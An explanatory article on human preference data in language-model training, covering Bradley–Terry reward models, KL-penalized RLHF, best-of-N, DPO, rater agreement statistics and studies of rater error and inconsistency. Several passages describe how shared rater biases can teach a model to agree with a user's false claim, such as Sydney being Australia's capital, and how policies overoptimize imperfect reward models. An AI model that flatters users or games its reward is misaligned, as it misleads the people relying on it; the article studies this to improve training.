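# Annotator Error and Disagreement in Human Preference Data, and What Models Learn from Them

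## What is human preference data, and how does it train a model?

To produce human preference data, people compare answers from a language model and mark the one they like better. Developers use this data late in training, after the model has learned to predict text, to shape its answers, including how long they are, what the model refuses, and whether it corrects a user's factual errors. The people who compare the answers are called raters (annotators or labellers in much of the literature). Each preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the one the rater preferred. Raters often disagree, and they sometimes pick the worse answer, so the model is also trained on their mistakes.

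Suppose a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. One answer corrects this to Canberra, the other agrees with the user, and a rater picks one. Some interfaces also record how strong the preference is, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale without one, but developers generally reduce this to a simple choice before training, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on the subject. The label is also purely relative. If both answers had agreed with the user, a rater with no tie button would still have picked one, and the label would not show that both were wrong.

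The standard procedure took shape at OpenAI with InstructGPT, a version of the GPT-3 language model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, which GPT-3 was trained to imitate. They then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts; a ranking of nine answers contains 36 preference pairs. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict the raters' choices. In the last step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model was trained to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

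### From labels to a reward

A reward model has to give each answer a number, and raters supply only choices. A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects the two. It assigns every answer a hidden score $r$, the reward, and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The formula also runs backwards: if A wins a share $p$ of the comparisons, then $r_A - r_B = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. When 75 raters in 100 prefer the correction about Canberra, the odds are three to one and the correction's reward is higher by log 3, about 1.10. A win rate of 60% gives 0.41, one of 90% gives 2.20, and an even split gives zero. Only differences have meaning, so adding five points to both answers changes nothing.

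This approach assumes that a single scale works for every rater and every quality of an answer. In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course, Lambert objects that preferences change over time, depend on framing and can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), and that one number has to combine honesty, tone, format and length. The model can still be fitted despite these problems, but they are a reason to treat the fitted number as a record of choices and to be cautious about calling it a measure of quality.

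Developers usually build the reward model from a copy of the language model, with a new last layer that outputs a single number. For each preference pair, the model scores the preferred answer $y_w$ and the other answer $y_l$ to the prompt $x$, and training adjusts its weights to lower the loss $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$. If the correction already scores 1.10 above the agreement, a label for the correction gives a loss of 0.29 and a label for the agreement gives a loss of 1.39. The label with the higher loss changes the weights more. Over many labels on one pair, the average loss is lowest when $\sigma$ of the reward difference equals the share of raters who chose the correction, so training pushes the model towards that share whether or not the raters are right. Because the same weights score every prompt, a label on the Sydney pair can also shift the scores of other answers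 that correct a user, for example about dates or drug doses.

To test how well reward models predict the choices of new raters, Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the unseen raters' choices, against 72.4% for the raters whose labels they had learned from. Most of what the models had learned was common to the raters, and that would include any mistakes the raters shared.

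### From a reward to a policy

In RLHF the model under training, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Formally the policy $\pi$ is a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, and the base policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is that distribution before preference training. The training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

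The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the base policy. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is the average, over the answers that the policy gives, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the base policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that the best policy multiplies the base probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the base policy corrects the Sydney user half the time and the reward difference is 1.10. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy corrects the user at odds of three to one, the same odds at which the raters preferred the correction. With $\beta = 0.5$ the odds are nine to one, and with $\beta = 0.1$ they are about 59,000 to one. A smaller $\beta$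 means more optimization pressure, which is a stronger push towards high-reward answers. With enough pressure, the model almost always gives the answer that three-quarters of the raters preferred, and the same would happen if that majority had preferred the answer that agreed with the user.

The penalty is usually justified on the grounds that a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those in its training data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as policies move away from such answers. They used one large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true ones. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models. The policies' scores from the smaller models kept rising, but their true scores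 rose at first and then fell. The labels contained no errors, because the large model defined what was correct, so optimising against an imperfect reward model can make a policy worse even without rater error. The experiments give the penalty only modest support, because it had much the same effect as stopping the training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

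Best-of-N selection does not change the policy. The model writes N answers to the prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. If the base policy corrects the Sydney user half the time and the reward model ranks every correction above every agreement, four drafts give the user a correction 94% of the time ($1 - 0.5^4$). Only the order of the scores matters, so a reward model that scored every agreement slightly above every correction would produce agreement just as often. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows that, in general, the reward model scores the selected answer above a fresh draft in N/(N+1) of comparisons, and that no policy at the same KL divergence from the base improves on this by as much as one percentage point. It gives the divergence as $\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$, which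 *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) treats as an upper bound. With eight drafts, the win rate is 89% and the divergence is at most 1.20. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its base for comparable gains.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, dispenses with the separate reward model. Their starting point is the solution given above. Since it ties every reward to a best policy, one can solve it for the reward, which comes out as $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, where only differences count, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

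$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

Training then needs only a fixed set of preference pairs and the base policy. Each step is designed to raise the probability of the preferred answer and lower that of the other. The step is larger the more the policy's implied rewards contradict the label, so a wrong label has the most effect when the policy already ranks the two answers correctly. If the rater picked the agreement about Sydney, DPO trains the policy to make the correction less likely.

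### Random error, systematic error and honest disagreement

Raters can choose the agreeing answer for reasons with very different effects on training. One is random error, a mistake unrelated to the content of the answers, such as hitting the wrong button or being tired and choosing without reading. These mistakes are just as likely when the agreeing answer is the better one, so over many pairs they don't favour any kind of answer. The flip rate measures random error as the probability that a label is the reverse of the correct one. With a flip rate of 10%, raters who all know the capital would still choose the correction about 90 times in 100, so the reward difference would shrink but not reverse.

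Systematic error repeatedly favours the same kind of answer. The raters may themselves believe that Sydney is the capital, or they may find the correction curt and the agreement pleasant. If 60% of them choose the agreement for either reason, the fitted reward difference is 0.41 in the wrong direction, and hiring more raters of the same sort only makes the estimate of that value more precise. A liking for agreement would do more damage than a false belief about Australia, because it would affect every prompt in which a user is mistaken. The choice of raters may therefore matter. Lambert repeats a question from John Schulman, one of the InstructGPT researchers, about whether the person who wrote the prompt should also label the answers, since a user who believes that Sydney is the capital is poorly placed to judge the correction. The InstructGPT raters were generally not the users who had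 written the prompts, which avoided this problem but meant that the raters had to guess what the users wanted.

In an honest disagreement, neither rater has made a mistake. Suppose two answers both correctly name Canberra as Australia's capital, but one is a single sentence and the other adds a paragraph on how the city became the capital. One rater prefers the short answer and another prefers the history. Both labels accurately report a preference, so a flip rate has no meaning here because there is no correct label to flip. Whether a disagreement counts as an error can depend on the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to prioritize helpfulness when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, so the same label could be right under one set of instructions and wrong under the other.

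It is often impossible to tell from the votes on a single pair which of these causes is at work. If the correction about Canberra wins by 60 to 40, the minority might be clicking carelessly, or they might enjoy agreement. If the two answers differ only in style, the same split might be purely a matter of taste. Bradley–Terry gives a difference of 0.41 in every case. Separating the causes requires something besides the votes: the true answer, a second judgement from the same rater, or a pattern across many pairs.

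### Human labels in 2026

Human labels are now one of several sources of feedback. When a program can check the result, as with a mathematics problem or code that must pass its tests, developers reward the model automatically. Lambert says preferences are for questions that have no right answer. By that division, the Sydney prompt hardly needs a rater, since a program could look for the word "Canberra", though it could not judge whether the correction was tactful. Real conversations often mix facts and manner in this way.

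A second substitute is an AI-written label. A language model compares the two answers, often following a list of written principles. Lambert's *Lecture 7*, from the same course, puts the cost at under a cent per prompt, against one to ten dollars or more for a human label, and reports that AI feedback became the default. Rubrics, which spread from late 2024, are lists of criteria for one prompt that an AI judge checks item by item. A rubric for the Sydney prompt might give most of its points for naming Canberra and a few for courtesy, and deduct some for endorsing the user's mistake. Both methods still depend on human judgement, because people write the principles and the rubric templates, and the judge is typically a model that has itself had preference training.

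According to Lambert, frontier laboratories nonetheless treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. He repeats a rule of thumb from early debates on the subject, that human labels have high noise and low bias while AI labels have the reverse. The claim that human labels have low bias is doubtful, and Lambert himself lists flattery, wordiness and formatting habits among the biases that pass from preference data into models. Rater error is therefore probably more than a matter of paying for enough labels to average out the noise.

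The balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown, because the laboratories disclose little about it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, confirms that the company still engages crowd workers for "preference selection" but gives no numbers. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to be trained with other models in a significant supervising role. That role could include preference labelling or many other kinds of supervision.

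European law has so far done little to change this. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, a duty that Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) examine in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that 20 summaries were missing and that the existing ones were very hard to find. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" as a type of text in the corpus. It says that feedback from users' thumbs buttons may go into training, but it does not name any preference dataset or give the number of labels.

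Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all of its human preference data and collection methods. This is partly because the data is expensive, with a smaller vendor contract costing about $500,000, and partly because the default contract terms often forbid publication. Raters' instructions usually stay private too. Outsiders therefore cannot trace a current commercial model's traits back to the labels behind them. Research on rater error has to rely largely on public datasets (the largest recent ones are NVIDIA's HelpSteer series), older systems such as InstructGPT whose makers published the details, and experiments that plant known errors in the labels.

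## How often do raters agree with one another?

The flip rate of a preference dataset is hard to measure because most prompts have no known correct label. Researchers can instead ask two people to judge the same pair and measure how often they pick the same answer. This rate, called inter-rater agreement, is the most common published measure of label quality. When raters have to choose one of two answers, they usually agree about 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random.

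### Raw agreement and agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 preference pairs, with the answers in each pair marked A and B.

| | Rater 2 picks A | Rater 2 picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 picks A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Rater 1 picks B | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 30 = 75 pairs, so their raw agreement is 75%. Some of that is luck. Rater 1 picks A 60% of the time and rater 2 picks it 55% of the time, so if neither had read a word they would still both pick A on 33% of pairs (0.60 × 0.55) and both pick B on 18% (0.40 × 0.45). Cohen's kappa subtracts this expected agreement $p_e$ from the observed agreement $p_o$ and divides by the most that the raters could have gained over chance:

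$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.75 - 0.51}{1 - 0.51} \approx 0.49$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes 0.6 as generally acceptable and 0.8 as strong agreement. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters.

Krippendorff's alpha is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled among the pairs. For the table above, it is also 0.49. Alpha can be used with any number of raters and with graded scales, on which a near miss should count less than a complete contradiction. A weighted version of Cohen's kappa also works with graded scales. With the common quadratic weights, a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one.

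Kappa and alpha can be low even when raters usually agree, if one answer is rare. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), raters said yes to a question labelled "Complete" in 11.8% of cases. At that rate, two raters would agree about 79% of the time by chance. Kappa was therefore 0.41, although the figures imply a raw agreement of about 88%. Preference labels seldom have this problem if the interface shuffles the order of the answers, because A and B then win about equally often. Chance agreement is then close to 50% and kappa is roughly twice the raw agreement minus one, so a raw agreement of 75% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.5, and 63% to about 0.26.

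### Agreement in published preference data

The best-known measurements are now history. They come from papers of 2020 to 2022, and the answers came from much weaker models than today's. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported that the raters who produced the training labels agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, plus or minus 1.5 points. A separate group of raters, who contributed no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time, plus or minus 1.3. The second group had skipped the screening test that the first group had to pass, so the test did not buy higher agreement. (It looked for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and for skill at spotting harmful text.)

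Close supervision does not remove disagreement either. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers trained their raters to judge summaries of Reddit posts, answered their questions in a chat room and monitored their labels throughout. The raters matched the researchers' choices 77% of the time, plus or minus 2 points. The researchers, who had defined the task, matched each other 73% of the time, plus or minus 4 points.

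Anthropic took a more relaxed approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). It chose crowdworkers by spot-checking their writing, on the theory that good writers would be good judges, and largely let them decide what "helpful" meant. The researchers then labelled about 320 test examples and agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, a rate they called poor. The sample may have been unusually hard, since the reward model's accuracy was several points lower on it than on the full test set. The largest reward model also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This would be expected if some of the crowdworkers' errors were random, because a model trained on many people's labels averages out individual mistakes.

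For *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), three new raters judged each of 1,000 items from the same helpfulness set. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25, which corresponds to about 62% raw agreement if the two choices are equally common. The new labels matched the originals 59% of the time. The interface blurred the text except where the rater pointed the mouse, so it recorded what each person read. Raters often skipped the ends of answers, particularly of the answer they rejected. Raters who disagreed had covered about as many of the words as raters who agreed (57% against 58%), but they read more slowly and were more likely to go back and forth between the answers. Hesitation seems to explain more of the disagreement here than skimming does, though raters don't normally have to uncover text with a mouse.

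Agreement is not consistently higher in newer datasets. MultiPref contains 10,461 preference pairs. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each pair has two labels from ordinary crowdworkers and two from experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a quadratic-weighted kappa of only 0.268 across MultiPref's raters and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, one of NVIDIA's datasets. It also reports that raters preferred different answers, and at least one had more than a slight preference, on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

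Expertise does not seem to help much. Jha (2026) calculated in *Whose Gold?* that two MultiPref experts looking at the same pair gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time. Their agreement was still somewhat better than chance, because raters could also call a tie, and did so for about a quarter of their labels. One expert who calls a tie and another who slightly prefers A count as disagreeing, so percentages from interfaces with and without a tie button can't be compared.

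HelpSteer2 shows that measured agreement depends on the instructions and on which data the publisher leaves out. Its raters graded each answer separately. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports an initial weighted kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness, which rose to 0.706 as the team and its vendor clarified how the guidelines applied to awkward cases. Zhang and colleagues' lower figure of 0.389 measures agreement on the difference between two answers' grades, which carries the noise of both. They also included the high-disagreement pairs that NVIDIA had removed from the public release. Anyone who measures agreement on the released data will therefore overestimate how much the raters agreed. The improvement from clearer guidelines is probably real, but it shows that raters applied the rules more uniformly, and the labels can still be poor if the rules are.

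One of the higher figures comes from *TaP* (2025), where raters agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, pairs of raters agreed on 72.1% of picks, almost exactly the InstructGPT figure from four years earlier, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42. The tasks and models differ too much to establish a trend, but nothing in these datasets suggests that developers have solved the problem of disagreement. Most of the chance-corrected values fall below the 0.6 threshold.

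### Item, rater or format?

Low agreement could come from ambiguous items, differences between people, or the way the question is put. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tried to separate these causes by having 33 computer science graduate students relabel 720 items from Anthropic's dataset, half from its helpfulness part and half from its harmlessness part. The students had an hour's training and deliberately vague instructions to judge "quality". Two students labelled each item, and each did so twice, at different times and in different formats. In one format, they chose between the two answers or declared no preference. In the other, they graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred the preferred answer from the grades.

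Format made little difference to overall agreement. Two students gave the same verdict 59% of the time when they compared answers directly and 54% when they graded them one at a time, with weighted kappas of 0.40 and 0.38. Developers usually collect comparisons because they assume people can compare answers more consistently than they can grade them, but these results don't support that assumption. Many of the disagreements were mild, and agreement rises to 81% for comparisons and 86% for grades if every case in which at least one student had no preference is counted as agreement.

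The question format changed which answer won. The same student, judging the same item in both formats, gave the same verdict only 60% of the time. On this strict count, changing the format altered the labels about as much as changing the rater, though kappa was higher for the same student, at 0.50. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also found that the typical rater scored similar prompts inconsistently.

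Dsouza and Kovatchev looked for items on which the two students' scores differed by three points or more. About 10% of the graded answers and 13% of the comparisons did, but the overlap between formats was only about a quarter. They conclude that very few items are ambiguous in every condition and that difficulty depends more on the experimental design than on the item. The second conclusion is less secure than it looks because, with two raters per item, whether an item produces a large disagreement is partly luck. The overlap would therefore be modest even if some items really were harder than others. Dsouza and Kovatchev also report that agreement becomes high once the ambiguous items are removed, but removing the items on which people disagree raises agreement whatever the quality of the labels.

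An appendix to *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller comparison between in-house experts, who had several rounds of training, and members of the public hired from outside. Both groups judged 209 items covering general knowledge, reasoning, tables and mathematics. Each item had two answers from the Baichuan2-13B model, and each group marked the first answer as better, the same or worse. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of items and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the rest, one group preferred one of the answers and the other rated them the same.

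Yan and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to judge 85 items. It agreed with the experts on 64% and with the outside raters on 44%. Their main text presents the 64% as a drop in consistency from the 70% for human raters, but the two numbers are not comparable. The team deliberately chose the 85 items with a focus on cases where the human groups disagreed, so any judge would have had trouble matching either group. On these contested items, GPT-4 sided with the experts more often than with the outside raters.

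### From agreement to an error rate

If every pair has a correct label, agreement can be turned into an estimate of how often raters are wrong. Say that two raters each err with probability $e$, independently of each other. They agree when both are right, with probability $(1-e)^2$, or both wrong, with probability $e^2$. Adding these gives

$$P(\text{agree}) = (1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e(1-e)$$

Setting this equal to the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's training raters gives an $e$ of about 16%, or between 15% and 18% with the margin of error. The second group's 77.3% gives 13%. Anthropic's 63% is the agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, who probably don't err equally often. If they did, each would be wrong about 25% of the time. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers would be wrong 37% of the time.

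The 16% is probably too low if some pairs are much harder than others. Raters who are always right on 45% of pairs and toss a coin on the other 55% would also agree about 72.5% of the time, but they would be wrong on more than 27% of pairs. However, part of the disagreement is a matter of taste, and counting it as error inflates the estimate.

A more serious weakness is that the equation has two solutions. An error rate of 84% produces the same 72.6% agreement as an error rate of 16%, because two raters who are both wrong also agree with each other. Nobody believes that raters are wrong 84% of the time across a whole dataset, but it is quite possible on a particular kind of prompt.

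### When raters share a mistake

Suppose two teams of two raters judge the same 100 preference pairs. In each pair, one answer is correct and the other is wrong but pleasing, such as one that agrees with a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Each rater on the first team wants the correct answer but makes a random mistake 20% of the time. Each rater on the second team prefers pleasing answers and picks the wrong one 80% of the time.

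| | Both pick the correct answer | Both pick the pleasing answer | Split | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful raters, 20% random error | 64 | 4 | 32 | 68% |
| Raters who like the pleasing answer | 4 | 64 | 32 | 68% |

Correcting for chance does not distinguish the two teams. The interface shuffles the order of the answers, so all four raters pick A about half the time, and kappa is 0.36 for both teams. A larger panel of similar raters would only give more consistent results. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, the panels' average grades had a reliability of 0.80, compared with an alpha of 0.57 for single grades.

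In a real dataset the pleasing answers would be mixed with ordinary ones, which makes the problem harder to see. Suppose raters err at random on 16% of ordinary pairs, and one pair in ten contains a wrong but pleasing answer that each rater picks 80% of the time. Agreement over the whole dataset would be 72.6%, compared with 73.1% without the pleasing answers, and that difference is well within InstructGPT's margin of error. But in the pairs with a pleasing answer, raters would choose the wrong answer four times as often as the correct one, and a reward model that fitted those labels would score the wrong answer 1.39 higher.

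Without assuming that raters err independently, we can infer little about their error rate from how often they agree. When two raters agree on 72.6% of pairs and each pair has a correct answer, at least one of them is wrong on the other 27.4%, so their average error rate is 13.7% or more. It could in principle be as high as 86.3%, if they were both wrong every time they agreed.

Comparing separate groups of raters is a partial check. Jha selected the 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. On 9.2% of these, the experts chose one answer and the crowdworkers chose the other. If those pairs have a correct answer, two people agreed on the wrong one each time. Experts and crowdworkers may still have the same standards, because a random error rate of 16% would alone produce disagreement between the groups on about 7%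 of the selected pairs, leaving ties aside. If both groups share a bias, such as favoring answers that sound assertive, the comparison won't reveal it.

High agreement among AI judges is open to the same doubt, because models trained on similar text may learn the same mistakes. Language models in *TaP* agreed with each other on more than 90% of samples, well above the human figure. Dsouza and Kovatchev used small models of up to eight billion parameters and counted the answer to which each model assigned a higher probability as its choice. These models also mostly agreed closely with one another (kappas of 0.75 and above), but less well with people.

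Early evidence suggests that human raters shared mistakes too. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that raters in an earlier project approved of summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor, because the raters were not judging the quality that the researchers had in mind. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but found that they still often preferred answers containing broken web links. Checking the links would reveal this mistake, but comparing raters with one another would not if most of them make it.

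## When raters disagree, is one of them wrong?

MultiPref includes two answers to whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One spends 356 words on the factors to consider, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. The raters disagreed about which answer was better. Calculating an error rate from agreement would count one side as wrong, but the split has at least four possible explanations. A rater may have clicked carelessly or stopped reading. The instructions may have left it unclear whether brevity counts. The raters may want different things from an assistant. Or they may have had no preference and chosen an answer because they were asked to.

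The right response depends on why the raters disagree. A developer should discard a careless label, rewrite unclear instructions, and keep both labels if the raters' tastes differ. If the raters had no preference, the model has nothing to learn from either label.

Similar lists of causes existed before language models became the main use of such labels. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), a paper on legal annotation, collects several of these lists, which include rater error, imprecise instructions, ambiguous text, personal opinion and changes in a rater's state of mind over time. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts causes by whether they lie in the data, the task or the rater. It also separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't. The causes can combine. If two groups of raters read an ambiguous sentence differently, a flaw in the text will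 look like a difference between people.

### Sorting disagreements by cause

Zhang and colleagues examined 100 disputed pairs from MultiPref and 100 from HelpSteer2 and listed ten causes of disagreement. The table shows the share of pairs in which they found each cause. A pair could have more than one cause, so each column adds up to about 160%.

| What the raters could have disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
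|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

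Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste and not from rater error, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The last row covers mistakes in the answers, such as invented facts, which one rater may have missed or forgiven. No row covers careless clicking, which nobody could identify by reading the answers. The percentages therefore describe reasonable grounds for disagreement, which may not be the raters' actual reasons. Sorting the disagreements also required judgement. When three of the researchers independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6.

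### Raters who disagree with themselves

A better test is to ask the same rater again. If two raters disagree because they have different values, each should give the same verdict the second time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this test to existing data, drawing on sixty years of research on surveys and decisions. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost random answers. Survey researchers call such responses non-attitudes. People without an opinion answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. People with constructed preferences do weigh something, but they form the judgement on the spot from whatever comes to mind. This is why a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate" can lead to different choices.

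The repeated judgements come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. They sorted the cases into four categories.

| Category | What lies behind the scores | Cases | Example |
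|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | A judgement that depends on what the rater happens to notice | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | Inattention or confusion about the task | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 |
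| Genuine preference | A real view, in this case an unsettled one | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with the user about insurrection leaders: 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, asking better questions where raters construct their preferences, and fixing the task where it produces artifacts. Genuine preferences should go into training, even when they conflict. Constructed preferences may still be usable. The researchers accept that if a rater chooses one answer in 75% of contexts, a developer can defend training on that as a weak preference.

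The sample contains only cases in which the scores changed, so the 57% does not estimate how many labels overall are non-attitudes. The figure also depends heavily on the kind of prompt. The researchers called a case a non-attitude largely when they could not imagine anyone having a preference about the exchange, and 26 of the 44 cases were social formulas or factual questions. They classified all but one of those as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or creative tasks. They argue that missing preferences are a particular problem for value judgements, but the non-attitudes they identified are about greetings, thanks and facts.

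Carelessness could also produce scores of 10, 50 and 100 for a greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and varies with wording and content. This is evidence that carelessness isn't the only explanation, but it doesn't show what caused any particular inconsistency. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot observe what a rater was thinking.

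How often raters contradict themselves is also unclear. The main text reports gaps of at least 15 points in 136 of 683 near-identical PRISM pairs, or 20%. A check in the appendix, at the same similarity threshold, puts the figure at 55% of almost 44,000 pairs, and the paper does not reconcile the two results.

### The same request in different words

Another test is to change the wording but keep the request the same. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar prompts and found seven pairs. One researcher judged that three pairs made the same request in different words, and that in the other four, one prompt was clearly more harmful.

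On the three pairs of equivalent prompts, 71% of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same rater gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximise a reactor's output by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. On the four unequal pairs, 8% of raters scored the milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points. In a follow-up survey of 15 people, about 13%, which would be two people, gave clearly different scores to equivalent content.

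In one of the equivalent pairs, both prompts ask how to find weaknesses in an app. Their scores averaged 48 and 49, although 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. Those differences went in both directions and cancelled out, as random error would. The reactor prompts, by contrast, averaged 80 and 65, so raters tended to find the first wording worse. This could be a systematic effect of wording, or the prompts may not be equivalent after all, since maximising output sounds more like an ordinary engineering goal than rapidly increasing reactivity does.

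The loose definition of similarity also inflates the inconsistency rate for PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues report that 36% of the paired scores were inconsistent, meaning at least 15 points apart, but they count all seven pairs, including the four for which they expected different scores. For example, raters scored a request for students' personal details 23 points higher on average than a request about how a school records grades. The researchers considered that order correct, but a rater whose two scores differed by that much would count as inconsistent.

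### Are less consistent raters more permissive?

The finding with the most direct consequences is about majority verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many scores drawn at random from the same rater}}$$

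A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The more consistent half of the raters judged content 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and raters' average ratios correlated with their average harm scores at −0.65. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether the content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If all raters shared the same opinion and the inconsistency were only random noise, the two halves should have had similar average harm scores.

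However, the ratio compares scores for different prompts on one theme, and some of those prompts really are worse than others, so it does not measure whether raters contradict themselves. Suppose one rater gives every prompt about privacy 95, while another gives the mild ones 20 and the serious ones 90. The second rater draws finer distinctions but will usually have the higher ratio. Strict raters whose scores for harmful themes cluster near 100 will look consistent for the same reason, so the scoring scale could produce part of the correlation. The source of the 18.6% is also hard to trace. An appendix describes a simulation with panels of five raters, in which the verdict flipped on 17 prompts when only consistent raters took part and on 11 when only inconsistent ones did, but it includes no explanation of how these counts relate to the percentage.

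Even if the ratio worked as intended, the stricter verdicts would not necessarily be correct. Demographics, politics and personality explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, so there is no obvious group of bad raters to remove. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered labels, and they call it an open question whether filtering would improve one. Their results do show that the way data is cleaned can also determine what counts as harmful.

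### Disagreement as information

One MultiPref prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer lists some, and the other says physical discipline is never acceptable. Raters who disagree here may have read both answers carefully. If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the model learns one position and gets no sign that raters were divided.

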